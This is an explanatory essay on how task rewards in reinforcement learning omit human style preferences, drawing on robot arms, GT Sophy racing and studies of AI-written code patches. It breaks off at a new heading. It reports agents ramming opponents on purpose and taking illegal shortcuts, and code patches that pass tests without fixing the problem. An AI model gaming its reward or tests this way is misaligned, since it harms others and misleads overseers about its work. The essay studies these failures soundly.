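# Human Style Preferences and Task Reward in Reinforcement Learning

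## Task, reward and style: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward in future. Engineers use this method to teach robots to walk and carry things, to build programs that play games, and to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The reward usually measures whether the system did its job, but the people who use the system tend to care about how it does the job as well.

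Suppose two robot arms each bring a cup of water to a person at a table. One moves smoothly and the other jerks and trembles, but both arrive at the same time with the water still in the cup. *RoboReward* (2026), a paper on general-purpose reward models for robots, lists a common reward for such tasks called binary success, which is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. Both arms score 1, so training on this reward favours neither, though the person probably prefers the smooth one. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), a set of user studies on robot arms that people direct with their gaze, participants complained that an arm was shaky and jerked, and one worried that it would spill or drop the cup. Another was pleased that the arm held out the cup with the handle towards the person.

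### The objective

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the standard vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is what the system knows about its situation at a given moment, here the room temperature. The action is what it does next, here turning the heater on or off. The reward is +1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, for example "on below 70, off above". At first the thermostat switches the heater more or less at random. Over many runs it learns to heat the room when it is cold, because doing so brings more reward. For the robot arm, the state would include joint angles and a camera image, and the action would be a speed for each joint. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action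 a probability.

What training tries to maximise is the expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps in the run. The sum inside the brackets is the return. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for an average over all the runs the policy might produce, because both the policy and the world can be partly random.

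Because of the discount, an arm's return depends on when it delivers. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of 1 on delivery, an arm that delivers at step 100 earns a return of about 0.37, and one that delivers at step 120 earns about 0.30. The two arms tie only because they deliver at the same step. If the lurching arm were slightly quicker, the same task reward would rank it above the smooth one.

According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), reinforcement learning tends to use rapid changes in the commands it sends to reach a high task reward. The resulting motion can be jittery, and a policy that worked in simulation can then fail on a real machine.

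People who train robots often use a more detailed reward than success alone. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that a success signal arrives at the end and carries little information about what happened on the way. A progress reward gives the robot a running score of how far along the task is. In the experiments of *RoboReward*, learned progress rewards trained robots nearly as well as the simulator's true rewards, while a learned success reward did significantly worse. But a progress reward still measures the task, so an arm that reaches the halfway point with jerky movements earns much the same as one that gets there smoothly.

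### Where a language model gets its reward

A language model is a policy too. The state is the user's prompt and the action is the answer. In the usual set-up, as Lambert describes it, the whole answer counts as one action and receives one reward, with no discounting.

Nobody has a formula for a clear and helpful explanation of opportunity cost, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the reward from people's judgments. It has three steps. Developers first train the model to answer questions at all, instead of merely continuing a text. They then collect comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers, and fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices. Finally they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern, the reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts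 and the last step used 31,000. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $r_\theta$ the reward model's score. The last part is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It holds the policy near $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this step, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. A larger $\beta$ means a tighter hold.

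Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if the answer $y$ matches the reference answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise, which *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes as $R(y,y^*)=\mathbf{1}[y\equiv y^*]$. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model puts its final answer in a box, a short pattern-matching script extracts the 77, and the reward is 1, "regardless of how the model arrived at it". For code, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs. Lambert's example is a function for the nth Fibonacci number, with tests at 0, 1 and 10. The sample solution calls itself twice at every step, so its running time grows exponentially with n. A plain loop would need only about n steps, but it would get the same reward of 1 because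 both versions pass the tests.

Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one. A failure is a sign that something is wrong, while a pass shows only that the checks found none of the faults they cover. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from this difference. Better tests can reduce it, but they would not show which of two correct programs a person would rather read.

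A reward model gives a single score for accuracy, clarity, completeness and helpfulness, so the score already includes some style, though it is hard to tell how much. A checker of final answers does not score style unless someone adds it.

### What counts as style

Style means how a system carries out a task, as distinct from whether it succeeds. This distinction predates the current wave of robot learning. *AMP* (2021), a method for animating simulated characters, splits the reward into one part for what the character should do and another for how it should do it. The same style reward can serve several tasks, and characters can perform one task in several styles, which is reasonable evidence that task and style can be separated in practice.

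Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, draw the line in the same place for robots that work by touch. Pushing a door is a task; slowly and forcefully are styles. They write the policy as $\pi(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the style that a particular user wants, so that the same state can call for different actions for different people. Their examples are mostly matters of degree. One person wants a gentle wipe of the table, another a firm one, another a bit more pressure than last time. Some passengers are comfortable in a cautious car that stays in the slow lane, and some want to save time. (Their robot learns its range of styles from recorded movements, and a language model then picks one to fit the user's request.)

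None of this yet says how to tell whether a robot has shown a given style. Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, offer a definition that a computer can apply. Take a recording of behaviour and cut it into short overlapping stretches. Choose a criterion, such as speed, and write a function that gives every stretch a label under that criterion, such as "slow" or "fast". A style is then the label of a stretch of behaviour, under a criterion, with respect to a task. To measure how well a whole run fits a target style $z$, they count the share of its steps that carry the right label:

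$$\hat S=\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t=0}^{|\tau|-1}\mathbf{1}\{z_t=z\}$$

where $|\tau|$ is the number of steps in the run and $z_t$ is the label at step $t$. They go on to turn such labels into a reward.

Labelling stretches is more practical than labelling whole runs because style can change along the way. A simulated humanoid that starts on its back has to stand up and accelerate before it can run, and a single "fast" label for the entire run would also cover the standing up. But the measure can understate a brief lapse that matters. If the cup-carrying arm moves smoothly for nine seconds and jerks in the tenth, as the person reaches for the cup, it scores 90% for smoothness, even though the person may remember only the jerk. Someone could write a criterion for the handover alone, but they would have to know that the handover mattered.

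With language models, style usually means tone and format, such as whether a reply is warm or blunt, and whether it uses flowing prose or headings and bullet points. Lambert gives two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the person to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm one acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick practice run, a good rest, and choosing one or two points that the audience should remember. That last suggestion adds advice as well as warmth. Lambert argues more generally that style is closely tied to the information itself, and disputes the view that RLHF is "just style transfer". This seems right, and it blurs the border between task and style, particularly in text, but the distinction is still useful.

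### Taste, unstated requirements and safety rules

People who say they prefer the smooth arm may mean quite different things by it.

People may prefer a style simply because they like it. A pure taste has no effect on the result, since the water arrives either way and nobody is worse off afterwards. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human--Robot Interaction* (2026), a user study for manufacturing, reports a similar case. When the robot slowed down during the avoidance phase of its movement, participants rated it as more hesitant, more fragile, weaker and rougher than when it sped up. Their workload stayed about the same, so the change in speed mainly affected how the robot came across. The differences in rating were also small (2.39 against roughly 2.3 on the scale from smooth to rough).

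Often, though, the preference stands for a requirement that nobody wrote down. A software team that asks for readable code is usually not asking for beauty. Somebody will have to fix that code next year, and readable code is easier to maintain. Tests that run today do not measure next year's repair. Robot designers reason in a similar way. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), the reward for a legged robot with an arm includes a smoothness term, and the stated reason is that oscillating joints could destabilise the robot or waste energy. For each joint the term depends on

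$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|a_{j,t}-a_{j,t-1}|}{\sigma}\right)$$

which equals 1 when the command to joint $j$ stays the same from one step to the next, and falls to about 0.37 when the command changes by $\sigma$. What the designers are after is a robot that stays upright and does not squander its power, and smoothness is a convenient thing to score on the way there.

One way to tell a taste from an unstated requirement is to ask whether the person would still care if something else met the need. A maintainer who had a perfect tool for tidying code might stop minding how the model wrote it, which would suggest that the preference was an unstated requirement. Someone who just likes smooth motion would still like it.

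A safety rule, unlike a taste, is not meant to be traded against anything. For example, no saving in delivery time justifies breaking the rule "Never swing hot tea towards someone's face". A taste, such as a fondness for gentle movement, can be added to the objective as a weighted term, but a safety rule belongs outside the objective, as a constraint that every acceptable policy must satisfy.

The same quality can be any of these. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) notes that jerky control can mean a poor experience for the user or, in severe cases, a safety problem. Asking people which behaviour they prefer does not settle which one it is. In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (2025), 29 of 40 responses favoured a robot whose handovers the researchers had tuned to people's preferences, but the count alone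 does not show whether those people enjoyed the feel of the handover or found the object easier to take.

### Who draws the line

Whoever writes the reward decides what is task and what is style. If the arm gets a reward of 1 whenever the cup arrives, spilling half the water is a matter of style. If the reward also depends on the water level, spilling becomes a failure of the task, even though only the reward has changed. Some developers of language models have made a style preference part of the reward in this way. DeepSeek R1 and Magistral, two models trained to reason at length before answering, received an extra reward for not switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. Lambert attributes this to the aim of giving users a better and more predictable experience.

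In one experiment by Petitbois and colleagues, a simulated two-legged runner has the task of getting as far forward as it can, and speed is one of the style criteria. Speed is therefore part of both the task and the style, and a request for the "slow" style conflicts directly with the task reward. In a different job, such as walking beside an elderly person, slowness could be the task.

If two policies perform equally well on the task, we can choose the one people prefer, but such ties are rare. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that existing ways of making a policy smoother can degrade its task performance as the smoothing gets stronger. Their own method lets the policy learn the rewarding behaviour first and then smooths it step by step, which preserves more of the return. Some conflicts are harder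 to reduce this way. For example, even a well-trained crawling policy may never be as fast as one that runs.

The central question is what training should do when the best-scoring policy is not the one people prefer. Petitbois and colleagues put style first, so they would look for the fastest crawl available, while a delivery company would probably choose the run.

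## How reward design leaves out the way people want a task done

Behaviour that people dislike often comes from a perfectly reasonable reward. "Bring the cup as fast as you can" is a fair description of what a delivery arm is for. A person who heard it would also know not to swing the cup, because people bring years of shared habits to such an instruction. A policy that starts from random network weights has only the reward to go on. (A language model is a partial exception, since it starts from human text.)

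### Omission and ties

A reward measures a few quantities, such as the time of arrival, and ignores the rest. If the return depends only on the measured quantities $x$, changing anything else about the run, $z$, doesn't affect the return, so training neither encourages nor discourages any particular $z$. Because of this omission, a robot rewarded only for its arrival time may move with a trembling hand or pass its elbow an inch from someone's ear.

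When a reward leaves out how people want a task done, many policies can tie for the best return. As with the smooth and the jerky arm, training favours neither of two policies with the same return, so whether the trained policy is graceful is a matter of luck. It depends on the random starting weights, which actions the network happened to try early, and details of the algorithm.

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017), an early example from DeepMind, trained simulated bodies to cross hurdles, gaps and slalom courses using a deliberately simple reward. The reward was mostly for forward speed, with a small penalty for effort. The humanoid also earned a bonus for each step it stayed up and lost reward for straying from the centre of the track. The reward had no term for jumping or crouching, but the bodies learned to do both where the terrain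 required it. The humanoid also developed gaits that the researchers called "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". They attributed this largely to its many joints, which gave it more ways to exploit what the task left unspecified.

Between runs that differed only in their random seed, the humanoid's behaviour varied far more than that of the simpler bodies. Some of this variation came with differences in learning speed or final performance, which suggests that some runs had got stuck on a worse solution. The rest did not, so those gaits were nearly tied in performance. For every terrain, the researchers also obtained several agents that both performed well and looked good. When different gaits perform equally well, someone can therefore train several policies and keep the one people like.

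A designer can also build in a style without noticing. According to *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), most earlier work on four-legged robots produced a trot. Designers hadn't asked for this gait, but they usually rewarded robots for matching a commanded velocity, and a trotting robot can hold its body at a nearly constant speed. The same reward tended to produce many small steps, so designers had to add another to make the robots lift their feet for longer. When the reward depended on reaching a position instead, the robot travelled diagonally with a lopsided three-phase gait, which nobody had asked for either.

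### Small costs and extreme results

Ties for the highest reward are fairly harmless, because people can choose among the tied behaviors. The problem is more serious when a quality that the reward ignores slightly reduces something that it counts.

Suppose the cup-carrying arm can move with any smoothness $s$ from 0, as jerky as the motors allow, to 10, as smooth as anyone could wish. Each point of smoothness delays the delivery by 0.4 of a step. The arm takes ten steps a second, so perfect smoothness costs 0.4 seconds in all. With a reward of 1 on delivery and a discount factor of 0.99, the return is

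$$J(s)=0.99^{\,100+0.4s}$$

Suppose also that the person at the table gains one point of satisfaction for each point of smoothness and loses one point for each extra second of waiting.

| Smoothness | Delivery step | Return | Person's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 104 | 0.3516 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 102 | 0.3587 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.3660 | 0 |

The return falls steadily as $s$ rises, so it is highest at $s=0$. The arm gives up all ten points of smoothness to save less than half a second. The reward ranks the three policies in the reverse of the person's order.

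Reducing the delay caused by smoothness does not make the best policy any smoother. If each point of smoothness delayed the cup by only 0.004 of a step, the smoothest and jerkiest arms would differ by about 0.04% in return, and the maximum would still be at $s=0$. The best policy changes only if jerkiness begins to hurt the task at some point. If water spilled below $s=3$ and the reward treated a spill as a failure, the best policy would be at $s=3$, the lowest smoothness that avoids a spill.

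Real training only approximately maximises reward, and a gain of 0.04% could easily be lost in the noise. But long runs do pick up small gains. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe a racing agent that was faster than 95% of the human players in their reference data within a day or two. It then trained for at least nine more days, cutting its lap times by tenths of a second.

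### The agent that scraped along walls

In *Acting with Style*, Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) examined why video game studios make so little use of reinforcement learning. They argued that designers need control over how an agent reaches its goal as well as over the goal itself. In their small experiment at Microsoft, which Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes in more detail, an agent had to reach a goal behind two walls on a flat map. The reward encouraged it to get closer to the goal as quickly as possible but left out its style of movement. The agent took the shortest path, bumping into the walls and dragging along them.

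The reward favored speed and did not penalize touching walls. Staying away from the walls lowered the reward, because the shortest way round a corner touches the corner. In a game, a character that grinds along a wall looks broken, and the researchers wanted the more central path that a human player would take. But the designer of a stealth game might want characters to creep along the edges of buildings. The same reward for speed would serve both games, so it cannot specify which path the designer wants.

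The traditional fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent is near a wall. When the penalty was too large, the agent kept much farther from walls than anyone wanted. A poor balance between the penalty and the rest of the reward could even send it to the spot farthest from every wall, where it stayed and ignored the goal. When the penalty was too small, the agent's behavior didn't visibly change. Each new penalty size required another training run, which could take hours.

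Aytemiz and colleagues proposed three changes to this routine. The first, preference learning, works much as it does in RLHF, except that a designer compares short clips of an agent that can already reach the goal. The method then adds the learned style reward to the task reward. Fifty comparisons were enough in this small task, but the researchers acted as the designer themselves and had not yet run a study with users.

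The Microsoft Research team also used potential-based shaping, which subtracts the previous step's style reward from the current step's total, so an agent that stops far from the walls gains nothing by staying there. In its standard form, the technique leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged. If the quickest route runs close to the wall, that route is still best. This protects the task but makes the technique an odd way to add style. The team reports that the agent showed the desired style while keeping its task reward high, so the effect probably depended on details of their version or on training that stopped short of the optimum.

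I think the most practical proposal is one that a designer can state in ordinary terms: reach the goal within 15 seconds, and show as much style as possible within that limit. An automatic schedule raises the weight on style while the agent has time to spare and lowers it as performance approaches the limit. The researchers tried five limits, from a task reward of 150, where the agent started, down to 110. At 150, the agent barely moved away from the walls because it had no task reward to give up. As the limit dropped, it kept farther away. Staying near the walls therefore earned more task reward than taking a more central path.

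### Penalties written by hand: GT Sophy

When a reward omits a preference, designers still usually add a penalty by hand, and the racing agent GT Sophy shows how much work this can take. Sony AI built GT Sophy to race the best human players of Gran Turismo, a realistic driving game. Racing has etiquette as well as rules. Human stewards review each incident and decide who, if anyone, deserves a penalty, based largely on context. They accept a little accidental contact. The game signaled to the agent when two cars had touched, but not who was to blame.

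Wurman and colleagues first rewarded the agent for each metre of progress along the track. That reward alone taught the agent to follow a fast opponent and collect reward without risking a crash, so they added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal loss for falling back. They also added a set of penalties, each with a weight they tuned by hand for each track.

| Penalty | When it applied | Size |
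|---|---|---|
| Off course | Three or more tyres out of bounds | Time off course multiplied by speed squared (by plain speed at Sarthe) |
| Wall | Contact with a wall | Contact time multiplied by speed squared |
| Tyre slip | Tyres sliding away from the direction they point (not at Sarthe) | Grows with the slip |
| Any collision | Contact with another car, whoever caused it | Fixed |
| Rear-end | Hitting a car in front | Square of the difference in velocity |
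| Unsporting collision | At Sarthe only: rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, or colliding in a curve unless the opponent hit the agent from behind | Fixed |

The team adopted a fixed penalty for any collision after first trying to judge from the situation whether the agent deserved one. The more accurately they tried to model blame, the more aggressive the resulting policies seemed to stewards and test drivers. The reward had probably left something out again, since the agent received no penalty for rough contact that the blame rule missed. Penalizing every collision closed that gap but sometimes punished the agent for other drivers' mistakes.

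On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the home of the Le Mans 24-hour race, cars exceeded 300 km/h and collisions were hard to avoid. Simply raising the collision penalty made the agent very timid, so an unsporting-collision penalty was added as a compromise.

Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that a week before the first public race, internal tests showed the racing agent crashing into opponents on purpose and blocking aggressively. Polyphony Digital's testers warned that stewards would disqualify it. The team changed the reward, trained new agents and tested them within the week.

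Wurman and colleagues tested the collision penalties by removing parts of them and racing the resulting agents at Sarthe. The agents became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards found them much too unsportsmanlike. The choice of training opponents also affected the agents' behavior. An agent trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive.

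The team also did not rely on the reward to choose the final driver. Training produced thousands of saved policies. The team first narrowed these to a Pareto front, meaning the policies that no other policy could beat on lap time, collisions or time off course without doing worse on another of the three. After further tests, a committee reviewed the results and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists and reported how it felt.

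### What happened in the races

Four copies of the agent GT Sophy raced against four of the world's best players on 2 July 2021. The humans won by 86 points to 70. GT Sophy won two of the three races but did badly at Sarthe, where points counted double. On the last lap, one copy passed Tomoaki Yamanaka, then braked and let him through when he tried to retake the position.

Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) attributes this timidity mainly to the training races rather than the collision penalties. The agent had rarely met opponents 30 to 75 metres ahead, and it slowed down whenever a car was in that range, even though the car posed no danger. Its practice opponents could not catch up once they fell behind, so it had little experience of cars trying to pass. The team added both situations to the training, built better opponents, and wrote a test that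 rejected policies that braked under pressure.

In the rematch on 21 October, GT Sophy took the top two places in every race and won 104–52, but it still sometimes drove too aggressively. At Sarthe, the stewards gave it two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The crowded start there had been so hard to get right that the team used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. They chose the first policy to be acceptable to test drivers without losing too many places.

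### What later versions changed

Kaushik Subramanian of Sony AI explains in GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next* that the team deliberately made GT Sophy 2.0, which became a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7 in November 2023, less than superhuman so that more players could enjoy racing it. When experts at Polyphony Digital objected to something the agent did, the team removed or changed the reward term most likely to have caused it, then tried again. They also wanted the agent to make mistakes, and one technique they tried was to ignore its control inputs at random moments so that it had to recover. A mistake in a corner lowers the old task reward, but a believable, enjoyable race was a large part of the task for this version.

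Version 2.1, released in March 2025, let players choose the agent's cars and adjust their tuning. Sony AI says it also trained this version for more sportsmanship, finesse and temperament. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of a paid add-on. Polyphony Digital called its racing the most authentic yet, but that is a marketing claim and does not measure etiquette.

Researchers have also tried having language models write the reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a one-sentence request to win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. The model wrote reward functions as code, including the weights. A second model compared the trained agents, and a person commented on the best one before the next round. After four rounds, all ten final agents stayed within the researchers' limits on collision time and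 time off course, which were based on GT Sophy's record. Only three of ten stayed within them when a language model gave the comments instead of a person.

Those limits are a rough measure of sportsmanship, and evaluations, like rewards, can leave things out. Earlier racing studies had relied on collision time, but some of the new agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts, so Ma and colleagues had to count time off course as well.

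### Does human style deserve weight?

People's preferences about how a task is done are not always worth protecting. Sometimes they are only habits, and an agent free to ignore them finds something better. Three leading drivers tried to beat GT Sophy's lap times on an empty track, with a ghost of its car to follow, and all three lost. One of them, Igor Fraga, told Wurman and colleagues that drivers tend to sacrifice some speed going into a corner for a better exit. GT Sophy carried more speed in and still came out as fast or faster, on a line he said people had never realised was possible. Valerio Gallo's best time on one track later fell from 114.466 to 114.181 seconds, though practice may explain part of the improvement. GT Sophy's controls were also choppier than Fraga's, partly because it acted only ten times a second. Requiring it to drive as smoothly as a human or to follow human racing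 lines might have made it slower.

Rewards written by experts can also reflect their designers' habits. Ma and colleagues found almost no relation between how closely a generated reward resembled Sony's and how well the agent trained on it placed in races. Three of their ten final agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent.

Style often carries requirements that nobody wrote down. Racing etiquette, for example, matters because a small bump at the wrong moment can make another driver lose control. The testers who objected a week before the first race had found a real defect, and they could not have found it by checking a list of rules because no precise list existed. Code that passes its tests and reasoning that ends in the right answer may also fail to meet unwritten requirements.

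Both arguments have good evidence, but from different situations. On an empty track, lap time is nearly all that matters, so the reward was close to complete and the drivers' habits added little. Once other people were racing, the reward was far from complete, and their complaints showed what it left out. Human style therefore deserves more weight when the reward covers less of what matters, particularly if other people are harmed by what it misses.

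When it is unclear whether a preference is a habit or a requirement, it helps to show people the unfamiliar behaviour along with its results. Yamanaka said of GT Sophy's original moves that "we will know it's reasonable once we see it". If people still object after a fair look, they probably have a reason, even if they cannot yet explain it. This works well for a racing line, because a lap can be timed in a couple of minutes. It works less well for a software patch whose problems appear a year later. In that case, it seems safer to follow the maintainer's preference until someone can measure its benefits.

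## What language models lose when only the answer is checked

Like the racing agent's reward, the checks used in RLVR cover only part of what people want. A test of a bug fix gives the same result whether the model changed one line or rewrote the whole program, and a check of the final answer to a math problem doesn't measure the solution's tone, order or clarity.

### Correct answers that differ only in style

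In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI describes training a reasoning model with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

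A positive advantage $A_i$ makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and eight of the 16 answers are correct. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so every correct answer has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one has −1. A clear solution and a muddled one get the same advantage if both end in the right number. If all 16 answers are correct, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question about which answer people would rather read.

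Small differences of this kind can matter a lot to a maintainer, someone who decides what goes into a shared codebase. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly to the error stream. The user gets the same text either way, so a test of the output passes. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will reach the file.

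### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured how often code that passes its tests would also satisfy a reviewer. In August 2025 it published a small study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the model's pull requests (proposed code changes) and judged that none was ready to merge.

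Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke formatting or typing rules. One did not work properly despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get each of the four ready to merge, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average for a whole task. The sample is very small, and the judges were not maintainers of the projects and knew where the patches came from.

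METR's follow-up in March 2026 fixed both weaknesses. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. These addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that grades patches with automated tests. The patches came from five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

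Blind review matters because many maintainers now distrust AI contributions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Maintainers usually gave no reason. When they did, the reasons ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me", which is a guess about the author and gives little information about the code. METR's maintainers could still have guessed the source in some cases, either by recognizing typical AI habits or by remembering the original human fix.

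The main analysis counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection, so the maintainers' merge rate could not exceed the test score. Any author, human or machine, would therefore show some gap. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

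After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 34.9 points without it. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for the maintainers' strictness towards human work.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had once accepted all of them. They rated about 85% of these patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. A verdict on a single patch therefore depends partly on the reviewer's taste, and one rejection is weak evidence of a defect.

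Only part of the 24 points concerns style. Maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection: the patch failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or had poor code quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Of these, only code quality bears on style. The other two are functional failures that the tests missed but better tests could catch.

The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly rose, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. So the newer models differed in style as well as in test performance.

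METR also estimated that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this estimate is much less certain. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap between test scores and merge rates also varied between projects, from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, its larger gap may reflect the project's standards or only that reviewer's strictness.

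The test differed from normal code review in ways that both hurt and helped the models. Each model had one attempt at each task, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments. The maintainers also reviewed patches without the automated checks that usually accompany a pull request. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier to pass. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

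### Results for newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in METR's study, and later models have done better on tests. Lu and colleagues, at the coding-agent company Cognition, built the FrontierCode benchmark with more than 20 open-source maintainers, who wrote the conditions under which they would merge a patch. Some conditions are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The others, such as readability, raise or lower the score. The benchmark can also limit the number of changed lines or files, so a patch that works can still score zero because it is too large.

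In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on the full set of 150. On the hardest 50 it scored 13.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These scores reflect more than style, because broken code also scores zero and the developers chose difficult tasks. They are also somewhat dated, since Cognition's leaderboard now shows version 2.0 of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

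Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) separated style from function more cleanly in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* by turning the written rules of 12 open-source projects into 823 automatic checks. SymPy, a mathematics library, limits the first line of a commit message (the note that accompanies a change) to 71 characters. Other rules cover documentation, the form of tests and how a contributor should run them. The researchers gave 500 tasks to four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and ran each model in two agent programs. The agents solved 82% of the tasks with one program and 84% with the other, but they broke 43.1% of the rules that applied.

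Part of the problem was that agents searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs, even though the prompt gave their location and included an instruction to read them. Putting all the rules in one local file raised compliance by 8.75 percentage points on average. Agents still broke roughly a third of the applicable rules, so not looking explains only some of the violations. Faulty checks may explain a few more, since two engineers inspected 150 checks and accepted only 87.2% of them.

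The projects also disagree about good style. Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask forbids one. A model has to find out which project it is working on and follow that project's rules, even when every test would pass without them, because learning to write generally tidy code won't satisfy both projects.

### Testing whether RLVR is the cause

None of these coding studies shows that RLVR made the models' style worse. They compare finished models that differ in training data, prompts and every stage of training, and the developers do not fully disclose any of these. Models also learn from public code of very uneven quality, which could produce untidy patches without any reinforcement learning. And a model that gets one attempt and no reviewer's comments may leave faults it could easily have fixed.

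A direct test would compare three copies of the same model. Researchers would leave one copy unchanged and train the other two on the same coding tasks for the same number of steps. They would reward one only for passing tests, and the other for passing tests and for following project rules or keeping its edits small. Maintainers would then review the patches without knowing which copy wrote them, and record complaints about style separately from complaints about function. The fairest comparison would use only issues that all three copies had solved, because a better model attempts harder fixes, which are naturally messier.

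If the copy rewarded only for passing tests drew more complaints about style than the unchanged copy, RLVR would have damaged its style. If those two drew equally many complaints and the copy with the extra reward drew fewer, RLVR would have failed to teach good style, which is a milder problem and needs a different fix. The coding studies don't show which case holds. Two experiments outside code review come closer, one on the language of a model's reasoning and one on its ability to stay in character.

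### Reasoning that mixes languages

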